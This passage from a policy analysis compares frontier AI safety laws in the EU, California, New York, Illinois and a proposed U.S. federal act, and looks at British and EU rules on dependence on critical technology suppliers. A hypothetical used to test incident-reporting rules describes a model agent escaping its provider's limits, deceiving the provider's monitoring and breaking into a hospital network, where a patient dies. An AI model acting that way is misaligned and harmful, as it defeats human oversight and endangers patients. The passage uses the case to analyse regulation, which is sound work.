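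The LessWrong essay points out that AI has no agreed measure of danger, whereas the nuclear industry has the expected frequency of damage to a reactor's core and finance has value at risk. But an agreed measure can still be unreliable. Haldane found that banks' estimates of value at risk for the same investments differed by a factor of three to five.

Even deciding which models a rule covers is difficult when the technology changes quickly. Anderljung and colleagues discuss a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations during training, but warn that as methods improve, developers will need less computing power to achieve the same abilities. If the amount needed halves every year, then in three years a model trained with an eighth of the threshold amount could match one that is exactly at the threshold today, and the rule would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation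 in Frontier AI Governance*, propose avoiding this problem by regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A company's size is easier to measure than its models' abilities, though a small company with a dangerous model could escape the law.

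## Where do the laws on frontier AI fall between the two?

Most laws on frontier AI lie between light-touch and prescriptive regulation. They require developers to write a safety plan and report certain incidents, but largely let them decide how safe a model must be. Two proposals explain how lawmakers could choose a middle course deliberately, one addressing how specific each duty should be and the other whom the law should cover.

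### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend choosing the level of detail separately for each duty. A duty can be specific when people understand the risk well and know what behaviour would reduce it. The case for detail is also stronger when companies need to know exactly what is required of them, or when their interests differ from the public's. Lawmakers then have to decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail. They should choose a body that has the expertise, can update the requirement quickly and has little reason to weaken it.

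One example from Schuett and colleagues is a policy in which a developer decides in advance which dangerous abilities would require extra safeguards, and promises to pause if it cannot provide them. In 2024 experts disagreed about which safeguards suited which abilities, and nobody had established the best way to test for those abilities. Schuett and colleagues therefore thought the law should require such a policy and describe its purpose, but not fix the thresholds. They recommend a similar approach to frontier AI generally. Lawmakers would start mostly with broad principles, have regulators watch closely how developers apply them, and write more rules as good practice becomes clear.

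Regulation can also become less prescriptive. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements, but these did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, and critics considered them too burdensome. From the 1990s, the regulators moved towards principles.

The regulator is the weak point in the plan for AI. Schuett and colleagues assume that officials have limited expertise and information, but can still judge a developer's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Suppose a developer claims that two weeks of testing is enough to make its model "safe and secure". An official can refuse if a rule requires four weeks, but with only the principle, the official has to win an argument against people who know the model far better. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects their assumptions might prefer more rules.

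Outages are easy to measure, so a duty to report them is easier to turn into a specific rule than a duty to control dangerous abilities. So far, however, lawmakers have set reporting deadlines for dangerous abilities rather than for outages.

### Covering developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large developers rather than to models, because models change too fast for rules to target them reliably. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when it had more computing power to work through a question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly took fewer than the 10<sup>26</sup> calculations that a Californian bill of that year used as its threshold.

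Even counting the calculations used to train a model is hard, because lawmakers have to decide whether to include failed training runs and the computing power used to produce artificial training data. If two states decide differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other. Lawmakers could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability, but developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities.

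Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an example, a rule covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. The law could then deal with risks that do not come from a single model, such as poor vetting of staff. For example, a developer might have a very capable agent that knows nothing about dangerous biology and a much weaker model that does know about it. Each might pass a safety test alone, but the two could be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose actions can make their products risky overnight, which usually cannot happen to a medicine already on the shelf.

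A developer might try to avoid the threshold by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such a trick would be obvious among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to cheaper models from smaller companies, though they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

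Research spending is also a poor measure of how many people depend on a company. Suppose one provider spends $2 billion a year on research and serves 50 hospitals, while another spends $300 million and serves 2,000 hospitals with an older model. The sample rule covers only the first provider, although a failure at the second would affect forty times as many hospitals.

### Four laws and a federal bill

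The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, as the Act defines it, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Hacker and colleagues note that many language models on the market exceed this threshold, and that the threshold is already being considered for revision.

Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from cyberattacks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can demand documents, test models, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The amendments it proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned the timetable for high-risk AI systems, not Article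 55.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice explains much of how providers can comply with the AI Act. A provider that signs the safety chapter writes a framework for managing risk, decides what level of risk it will accept, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and large-scale manipulation. A provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

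California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

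New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In 2028, Illinois will become the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

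The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It combines a model threshold with company thresholds. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations must report incidents and publish a report on each new model they release. A "large" developer must also register, publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit. A developer counts as large if it spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $10 billion and $5 billion.

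| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Who checks | Highest fine | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, or that the Commission designates | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Principles-based, with a management-based code |
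| California SB 53, in force | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Management-based |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Register, publish a framework, report incidents | A state AI office and the attorney general | $1 million for a first violation | Management-based |
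| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to the other two states, with yearly audits from 2028 | Independent auditors and the state | A civil penalty | Management-based |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, with more duties for larger ones | Report incidents, register, publish and follow a framework, undergo audits | Commerce Department, licensed auditors, federal and state attorneys general | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Management-based, with prescriptive powers |

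All five therefore rely mainly on management-based regulation, although each also has some specific rules, such as a reporting deadline. They differ more in how closely anyone examines the developer's plan. Suppose a plan promises one day of testing for each new model. An auditor who checks only compliance would ask whether the developer tested for a day. The FRONTIER Act requires this kind of audit for large developers. Very large ones also need a licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate, including whether one day of testing is enough.

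Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $30 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 4 per cent, the expected damage is $40 billion and the model fails. An evaluator may have no reliable way to tell 1 per cent from 4 per cent, so the standard leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgement.

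The penalties also differ. For a provider with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine is $1.2 billion, or 11 days' revenue. A single $1 million fine in California is about 13 minutes' revenue. The FRONTIER Act would count each day of a violation separately, so a report filed 30 days late could cost $30 million, or between six and seven hours' revenue. The smaller fines may still matter to a company that fears bad publicity, but they would be too small to make a costly safeguard worth buying.

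### The dispute in Washington

Several federal proposals would override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft, from June, in which Obernolte and Trahan proposed doing so for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry has made the opposite complaint, and one critic objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" in a bipartisan draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

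The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still enforce their general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI.

Supporters want to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork", as one of them puts it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework helps only if it overrides state law. So far the patchwork is three similar laws, and sending one incident report to three states takes little work. The argument would be stronger if the states began to define models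 or incidents differently, as Ball and Ramakrishnan fear.

The FRONTIER Act could override these state laws without weakening regulation, because it has a shorter reporting deadline than California's law, a broader definition of an incident and larger fines. But it would prevent states from tightening their own rules if the federal ones proved too weak. It is unclear from the summary whether a state could still require reports of ordinary outages, because "incident reporting" might cover all incidents or only those involving catastrophic risk.

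As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill since 23 July, when the House referred it to two committees. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face intrusion, new language on containing models.

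Senators were discussing a different design, which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof that they had done so (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The government could also block unsafe models, and the law would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This would be principles-based regulation with a severe penalty. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) calls the Senate bill the most likely route to a law in 2026, but reports that negotiators disagreed about how far it should go.

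In October the Senate Commerce Committee's leading Democrat, Maria Cantwell, published a separate framework for catastrophic risks. On the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers for harm, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The House proposal relies on liability, as supporters of light-touch regulation often prefer, but it would increase developers' liability.

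Later that month Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, a provision that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite.

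An important difference is whether a court rules before or after a model is suspended. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model first, and the developer could challenge the order afterwards. If a court took ten days to decide, Anthropic's version would leave a dangerous model running during that time, while the FRONTIER Act would leave customers without a safe model if the government was mistaken. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the stricter test, since a government order led it to disable two models in June, but its customers also have an interest in avoiding mistaken orders.

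President Trump's statements in November do not make clear which approach the White House would accept. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). He was less welcoming of them in his Shenzhen speech on 19 November. As of early December 2026, California's law remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are still due to take effect in January.

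### A dangerous act and a six-hour outage

Two hypothetical events show what these laws require companies to report. In the first, a released model working as an agent escapes the limits its provider set, deceives the provider's monitoring system and breaks into a hospital's network. Equipment stops working and a patient dies. In the second, a routing error takes a major provider's models offline for six hours. Thousands of hospitals, banks and shops lose service, but no model does anything dangerous.

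| Law | Model breaks into a hospital and a patient dies | Six-hour outage |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Report to the AI Office without undue delay. Under the Code, within 5 days for the intrusion and 10 days for the death | Normally no report |
| California SB 53 | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | No report |
| New York RAISE Act | Report to the state's AI office within 72 hours | No report |
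| Illinois SB 315 | Probably a report, since the law resembles the other two | Probably no report |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours | No report |

If the model in the first event still threatened other patients, California's law would also require the provider to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule. Otherwise, if the provider discovered the intrusion at noon on a Monday, it would have until noon on Thursday to report it in New York and more than a week and a half longer in California.

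The result changes if nobody is hurt, because California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It counts deception of the developer only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act keeps that condition for deception but removes the injury requirement for loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, takes this to mean that a developer would have to report every model that breaks out of a test environment. That seems plausible, but the bill's definitions do not explain "loss of control", and a developer might argue that it never lost control of an agent it stopped within a minute.

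A June 2026 proposal for AI relied on the term "severe risk" without defining it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the proposal and says Congress has had this trouble before. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later, according to the paper, officials had not settled which incidents were serious enough to report.

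Another U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would go further by requiring developers to report near misses, in which only luck or someone other than the developer prevented serious harm. For example, a developer would have to report that its model gave a user working instructions for a weapon, even if the user had no wish to build it. The commerce secretary would set the deadline for reports.

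If the FRONTIER Act had applied to the Medicare breach, and the breach had counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August, nearly four weeks before the company told the Australian agency. But the report would have gone confidentially to the Commerce Department, and the bill's reporting section does not require a developer to notify the organisation its model broke into.

The six-hour outage does not meet any part of the FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident. Nobody gained access to the model's parameters, the model did not deceive its developer, and the developer did not lose control of it. The remaining part of the definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also come from the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious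 crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. California's law lists the same causes.

Suppose the outage costs 100,000 customers an average of $20,000 each. Even if all $2 billion counted as lost property, the provider would not have to report it, because the model did none of the things on the list. An early version of New York's bill, on the State Senate website, would have given the same result, because it counted an event as a safety incident only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

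The EU's law comes closest to covering the outage. It defines a serious incident partly by its consequences, which include a person's death and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Most six-hour outages are reversible, but the definition also covers indirect causes of death, so a provider might have to report an outage if a patient died because a hospital lost the model. A lawyer could still dispute whether a model that is merely unavailable has malfunctioned in the law's sense.

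Whether the FRONTIER Act requires a provider to report an outage depends more on the cause than on the effect on customers. If an intruder had altered the model's parameters and the provider had shut the model down for six hours to repair it, the Act would have required a report within 72 hours, even though the hospitals would have lost the same service.

Lawmakers may have had good reasons not to require reports of outages. Customers notice an outage at once, and providers publish their own records of downtime, while a model's escape can stay secret for months. Reports of every small fault would also make the serious ones easier to miss, but a threshold could solve that. A duty to report only outages of more than four hours would have covered OpenAI's outage on 23 July 2026 but none of those on 3 September.

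### Dangerous capability or concentration?

These laws mainly address dangerous capability. If a provider's share of the market rose from 30 to 90 per cent while its models stayed the same, three times as many organisations would depend on it. Its higher revenue might take it over a threshold for stricter duties, but if it already had the strictest duties, none of the five laws would require it to do anything more about outages. It would not have to arrange a backup, keep old models available or tell a regulator which hospitals use its models. Some financial rules cover dependence on suppliers, but they are a separate body of law.

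The EU's AI Act takes some account of how widely customers use a model. The Commission can designate a model below the computing threshold as posing systemic risk, and one criterion is whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This could bring a popular older model under the Act. But Hacker and colleagues point out that the criteria remain tied to a definition based on the most advanced models. Designation also brings the same duties under Article 55, which do not include keeping the service running.

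Hacker and colleagues think another EU law, the Digital Services Act, identifies systemic risk better. It applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a threshold based on how many people a failure could reach. The risks the Act lists include illegal content and harm to elections, but not the loss of a service that businesses need. A similar threshold for AI would identify the providers that matter most for common exposure, but lawmakers would still have to write duties to address that exposure.

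The laws indirectly reduce some risks of dependence. Better protection against theft and tampering makes an attacker less likely to corrupt a model that thousands of organisations use. An auditor examining a developer's controls for catastrophic risk might also notice a weakness that could cause an outage.

The power to suspend a model works in the opposite direction. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, two and a half times as long as the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and a final order could last 90 days. According to the bill's summary, the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent, but the summary doesn't mention notice for the hospitals and banks that would lose the model.

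## Which rules deal with dependence on a few suppliers?

Some financial regulators can require the companies that banks rely on to keep their services running, whereas frontier safety laws do not require this of AI providers. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a technology company as a critical third party, a supplier that financial authorities oversee directly because its failure could disrupt many financial firms. By early December 2026 it had designated nine, none of which mainly develops frontier models.

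### How Britain designates a supplier

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, has monitored firms' reliance on outside suppliers since 2017. In 2023, Parliament gave the Treasury the power to designate suppliers as critical third parties. According to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), it may do so only if it believes that a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the British financial system, or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how far essential activities depend on those services, and how many and what kinds of financial firms use them.

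The process normally has four steps:

1. The financial regulators recommend a supplier to the Treasury.
2. The Treasury writes to the supplier, which usually has three months to respond.
3. The Treasury consults the regulators, weighs the evidence and usually decides within another three months.
4. If it designates the supplier, it publishes regulations naming the legal entity, and tells the company which of its services it considers critical. Parliament does not vote.

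The regulators can later recommend removing a designation. Six months is a long time in the AI market, where a leading provider can lose more than half its share in a year.

### What the regulators can demand

Three regulators share the job: the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. Under the rules in the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), they can order a supplier in writing to do something or stop doing it, demand information from it, bring in outside experts to review it, and discipline it.

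A designated supplier must assess its resilience within three months and then every year, and share the yearly assessment with its financial customers. It must map what each critical service relies on, control changes to its systems, and test whether it could keep operating in severe but plausible conditions. It must also report serious incidents and plan for how a service would end.

Most of this is management-based regulation, backed by prescriptive powers. For example, the supplier sets its own limit on how much disruption to each service it will tolerate. In the draft rules, the regulators expected the supplier to take account of its customers' limits, but they later dropped that expectation. If a bank aims to restore payments within four hours and its supplier's limit is twelve, the bank needs its own way to make payments during the other eight.

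As a last resort, the regulators can bar a supplier from serving financial firms, but this would cause the kind of disruption they are trying to prevent. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar worry about emergency switches for AI. Some members of the consortium, a panel from finance, technology and universities, feared that switching off one system could also block payments.

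The regime applies only to the critical services that a supplier sells to financial firms. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, regulators may therefore oversee the cloud but not the model. The supply-chain rules could affect a model developer indirectly, because a designated supplier must manage the risks from any company essential to its critical services. If a designated payments company could not operate without one developer's model, it would have to manage that dependence, but regulators would not oversee the developer.

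### Nine designations

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of the year. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that, in its April reply, the Treasury said it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026. The Treasury did not commit to designating any AI developer. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained of "apparent inertia" at the Treasury, according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*.

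The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names the British or European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock manages money and also sells investment software, and Bloomberg sells financial data. The other three help financial firms process payments or trades.

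The Treasury has therefore acted on the committee's recommendation for cloud but not for AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models, but the Treasury chose them because they are the largest cloud suppliers to British finance.

The Bank's view in April helps explain the caution. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote that firms did not yet appear to use advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, but that the risk could grow rapidly. She added that the Treasury could designate an AI supplier whose failure would threaten stability. A survey published by the Bank and the FCA in October found that generative AI already made up more than half of firms' AI systems. This seems to weaken the April assessment, though it does not prove that any one developer meets the legal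 test.

Hillier said after the July designations that the government might one day need to consider specific AI firms, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). The law firm also cites the Mills Review, an independent report for the FCA, which forecasts that much of finance's critical infrastructure will run on AI by 2030. The Treasury still intends to designate only a few suppliers. If the regulators recommended designating an AI developer in January 2027, a decision would normally come in July.

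Designating Anthropic would have let British regulators require it to plan with its customers for a sudden loss of service. Designation would not have prevented the American order that took two of the company's models offline in June 2026, because British regulators have no authority over the American government.

### Europe and the United States

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, places duties on financial firms and their suppliers. Firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier, and have exit plans for important services. Three EU regulators can also designate suppliers as critical and supervise them directly. They named 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical'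 tech providers for finance industry* (2025). None of the 19 mainly develops frontier models.

The EU regulators say they aim to "promote the sound management of ICT risk" (risk from information and communications technology), as quoted in National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. They mainly make recommendations, but they can impose a daily penalty on a supplier that refuses to cooperate with their inspections or requests for information. The penalty can be up to 1 per cent of average daily worldwide revenue and can last up to six months. For a supplier with €40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is about €1.1 million a day, or €200 million over six months. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms stop using a supplier.

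The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets American banking regulators examine companies that do certain work for banks, such as bookkeeping, as if the banks did the work themselves. A model that processes loan records would probably fall under the Act, while a general research assistant might not. A 2021 rule also requires companies covered by the Act to tell affected banks promptly about computer incidents that seriously disrupt service for four hours or more. An AI provider covered by the Act might therefore have to tell its bank customers, but not its hospital customers, about a six-hour outage that it would not have to report under any of the frontier safety laws.

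### Rehearsing a failure

According to HSF Kramer, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of July 2026 warned that advances in frontier AI had increased the risk of cyberattacks and breakdowns, and had made it more important to put the regime for critical third parties into operation. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, notes that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once, even without a successful attack. It adds that the Bank also expects important technology suppliers to be able to withstand disruption even if the Treasury has not designated them as critical third parties.

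The Bank will include frontier AI in its 2027 stress test of cyber and operational resilience, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In such a test, regulators describe an invented incident and firms work out how they would respond and recover. The Bank can then look for problems that no single firm would notice, such as five banks all planning to use the same backup.

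In October 2026, regulators and financial firms rehearsed for the disruption of a global cloud company. Another exercise, planned for December, will cover how the authorities would coordinate their response to several AI-related incidents at once.

The 2027 test's scenario will determine what it reveals about dependence on suppliers. Business Quarter's account emphasises cyberattacks and the disruption they cause, and 88 per cent of firms in the Bank and FCA's research expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. But a bank could be well defended against an AI-assisted attack and still be unable to work without the model it uses. A scenario in which a widely used model becomes unavailable for eighteen days would test this dependence directly, and the events of June 2026 show that such a scenario is plausible.

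### Tools for reducing dependence

Lawmakers could use several other tools, inside and outside finance. Most can be light-touch or prescriptive, depending on whether they are mandatory.

| Tool | What it interrupts | Light-touch form | Prescriptive form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested exit plans | A loss of service that grows into a backlog | Advice to customers | A yearly drill with a time limit |
| Portability | The difficulty of leaving a provider | Voluntary common formats | A duty to support common formats and transfer customers' data |
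| Notice of model changes | An untested model reaching everyone at once | A promise in the contract | A fixed minimum notice period |
| Mapping of dependencies | Common exposure that nobody can see | Voluntary disclosure | A compulsory register |
| Open-weight fallbacks | Loss of access to a hosted model | Public tests of suitable models | A duty on critical services to keep one ready |
| Competition remedies | Growth in the largest provider's share | General competition law | Advance bans on bundling or exclusive deals |
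| Minimum standards | The original failure | An industry code | Binding recovery times, with inspections |

**Exit plans** limit the damage after a failure. Suppose a bank's model checks 6,000 suspicious payments a day and its staff can check 1,500. If the model is unavailable for eighteen days, the backlog reaches 81,000 payments, which staff would need 54 days to clear after the model returns. If the bank can move to another model in three days, the backlog is 13,500 and takes nine days to clear. The cost is mainly staff time for drills, plus keeping people who can still do the work. An untested written plan costs much less but may fail when the bank needs it. A duty to have a plan is management-based, but adding a three-day limit would make it prescriptive.

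**Portability** makes exit plans easier to carry out. Unlike most companies, Form3 runs its payment service on several clouds at once, so it has nothing to move when one fails. Doing the same with models is harder, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions. If a company uses AI for 200 tasks and needs two days to test each one on a second model, the first round takes 400 working days, and much of that work has to be repeated whenever either model changes. Common formats would make data and software easier to move, but would not reduce the work of checking the answers. They could also delay features that the formats do not cover. Even a fully portable task may go wrong in the same way on both models, because rival models often make the same mistakes.

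**Notice of model changes** gives customers time to test them, though it doesn't help in an outage. Members of the AI Consortium said that suppliers often change their models at short notice and that firms have little control over the timing. Suppose keeping an old model available costs a provider $500,000 a day more than its remaining customers pay. Extending notice from 30 to 90 days would then cost $30 million, or $1,500 for each of 20,000 business customers. That seems a reasonable price for a hospital, but probably not for a company that uses the model to draft emails, so a law could reserve the longer period for customers that provide essential services. Urgent security fixes would need an exception.

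**Mapping** which firms rely on which suppliers prevents nothing by itself, but several other tools depend on it. The Treasury cannot judge how many firms rely on a model developer if the firms' suppliers do not reveal which model they use. From 18 March 2027, new rules will require British financial firms to report operational incidents and their use of third parties. The regulators also expect to use these reports when they recommend suppliers for designation. If 1,500 firms each spent ten working days a year on the reports, at £600 a day, the total cost would be £9 million a year. The reports will be of little use for tracking dependence on AI developers unless they name the underlying model. Members of the AI Consortium are working with an industry group to make these supply chains easier to see.

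**Open-weight fallbacks** keep working through outages, bankruptcies and foreign export orders. The main cost is idle computing power. Suppose ten banks would each pay £2 million a year for enough standby machines to do all their AI work. They could instead share enough machines for two banks and pay £4 million in total rather than £20 million. This works well if they lose their usual models at different times, but when a shared provider fails, all ten need the machines at once. The pool could then do only a fifth of each bank's work, which may be enough if the banks have agreed in advance which fifth cannot wait. Fallbacks also need security updates and regular tests. A duty to keep one therefore makes more sense for payments and hospital pharmacies than for the whole economy.

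**Competition remedies** deal with concentration more directly, but slowly. If a regulator could split a provider that has 55 per cent of API spending into two equal companies, the concentration index for the 2026 market would fall from 4,067 to about 2,550. An outage at either company would affect half as many customers, if the two did not share a data centre. The number of customers who lose service over a year would stay about the same, because two companies could fail instead of one. Both would also start with the same models, so their mistakes would overlap almost completely until they developed new ones. A split might also lose some of the savings from serving many customers with one model. Milder remedies, such as stopping a cloud company from bundling its own model with its other services, cost less but do not guarantee that customers will choose different suppliers.

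**Minimum standards** are the most prescriptive of these tools, and the only one aimed mainly at preventing the provider from failing. They could require staged updates, spare capacity and a maximum recovery time. Britain already imposes broad resilience requirements on designated suppliers. An industry group has published a voluntary template for other AI suppliers to finance, for dividing security responsibilities between supplier and customer. Voluntary standards cost little and are easy to revise, but a supplier with strong bargaining power can ignore them. When the regulators consulted on the rules for critical third parties, suppliers wanted to rely on their existing tests and certificates, while financial firms wanted more information and accountability, evidently because they could not get everything they wanted through contracts.

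### Does designation favour the designated?

Critics of designation worry that customers will treat it as an official endorsement. To prevent this, the regulators proposed rules on how suppliers may refer to designation in public. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) also states that designation is not the same as authorisation, and the Treasury told MPs that designation implies no judgement on a supplier's quality, security or reliability. Banks are still responsible for managing their own suppliers.

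But even a bank that understands all this can have good reason to prefer a designated supplier, because the supplier has to share its yearly assessment. If a bank spends £200,000 a year checking an ordinary supplier but only £50,000 checking a designated one, the ordinary supplier has to offer £150,000 more in lower prices or better service to compete. Websites seem to have made a similar choice after the GDPR took effect. Lenders might also take designation as a sign that a company is too big to fail.

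Designation also imposes costs on the supplier, such as testing and reporting, that its smaller rivals avoid. These costs are probably minor for a company the size of Microsoft, so designation may well favour the largest suppliers overall. The British regime is too new to have produced evidence either way. Regulators could reduce the advantage by letting smaller suppliers volunteer for the same assessment at a price they can afford.

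### Hospitals, utilities and government

Rules for suppliers to financial firms protect other sectors only incidentally. When the Treasury designated the four cloud companies, it reported that more than 65 per cent of British organisations relied on them (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). Dependence on these companies therefore extends well beyond finance, but the regulators' new powers cover only the services supplied to financial firms. A power company or tax office that uses the same cloud has no right to see the supplier's yearly assessment, and the financial regulators have no duty to consider how an outage would affect the people that organisation serves.

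Other sectors will still benefit somewhat. If a cloud company makes a data centre more reliable for banks, hospitals that use the same data centre benefit too. This shared benefit does not extend to scarce capacity. Suppose that after an outage, a provider has computing power for only 40 per cent of its normal load. If it faces penalties for delays to banks but not to hospitals, it has a reason to reconnect the banks first, even when a hospital's need is more urgent.

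Britain has considered a wider approach in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. The bill included a power to designate critical suppliers to sectors such as health and energy. It focused on the security of networks and information systems, so it covered a cyberattack on an AI provider better than a faulty model or a provider's decision to withdraw one.

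If every sector copied the financial regime, a provider serving banks, hospitals, power companies and government departments might have to complete four assessments and report the same outage four times while its engineers were trying to repair it. One authority could instead collect a single report and share it, and sector regulators could set recovery times for their own services. Someone would still have to decide which customers to reconnect first when the provider cannot serve them all, and financial regulators have neither the mandate nor the expertise to make that choice for a hospital.
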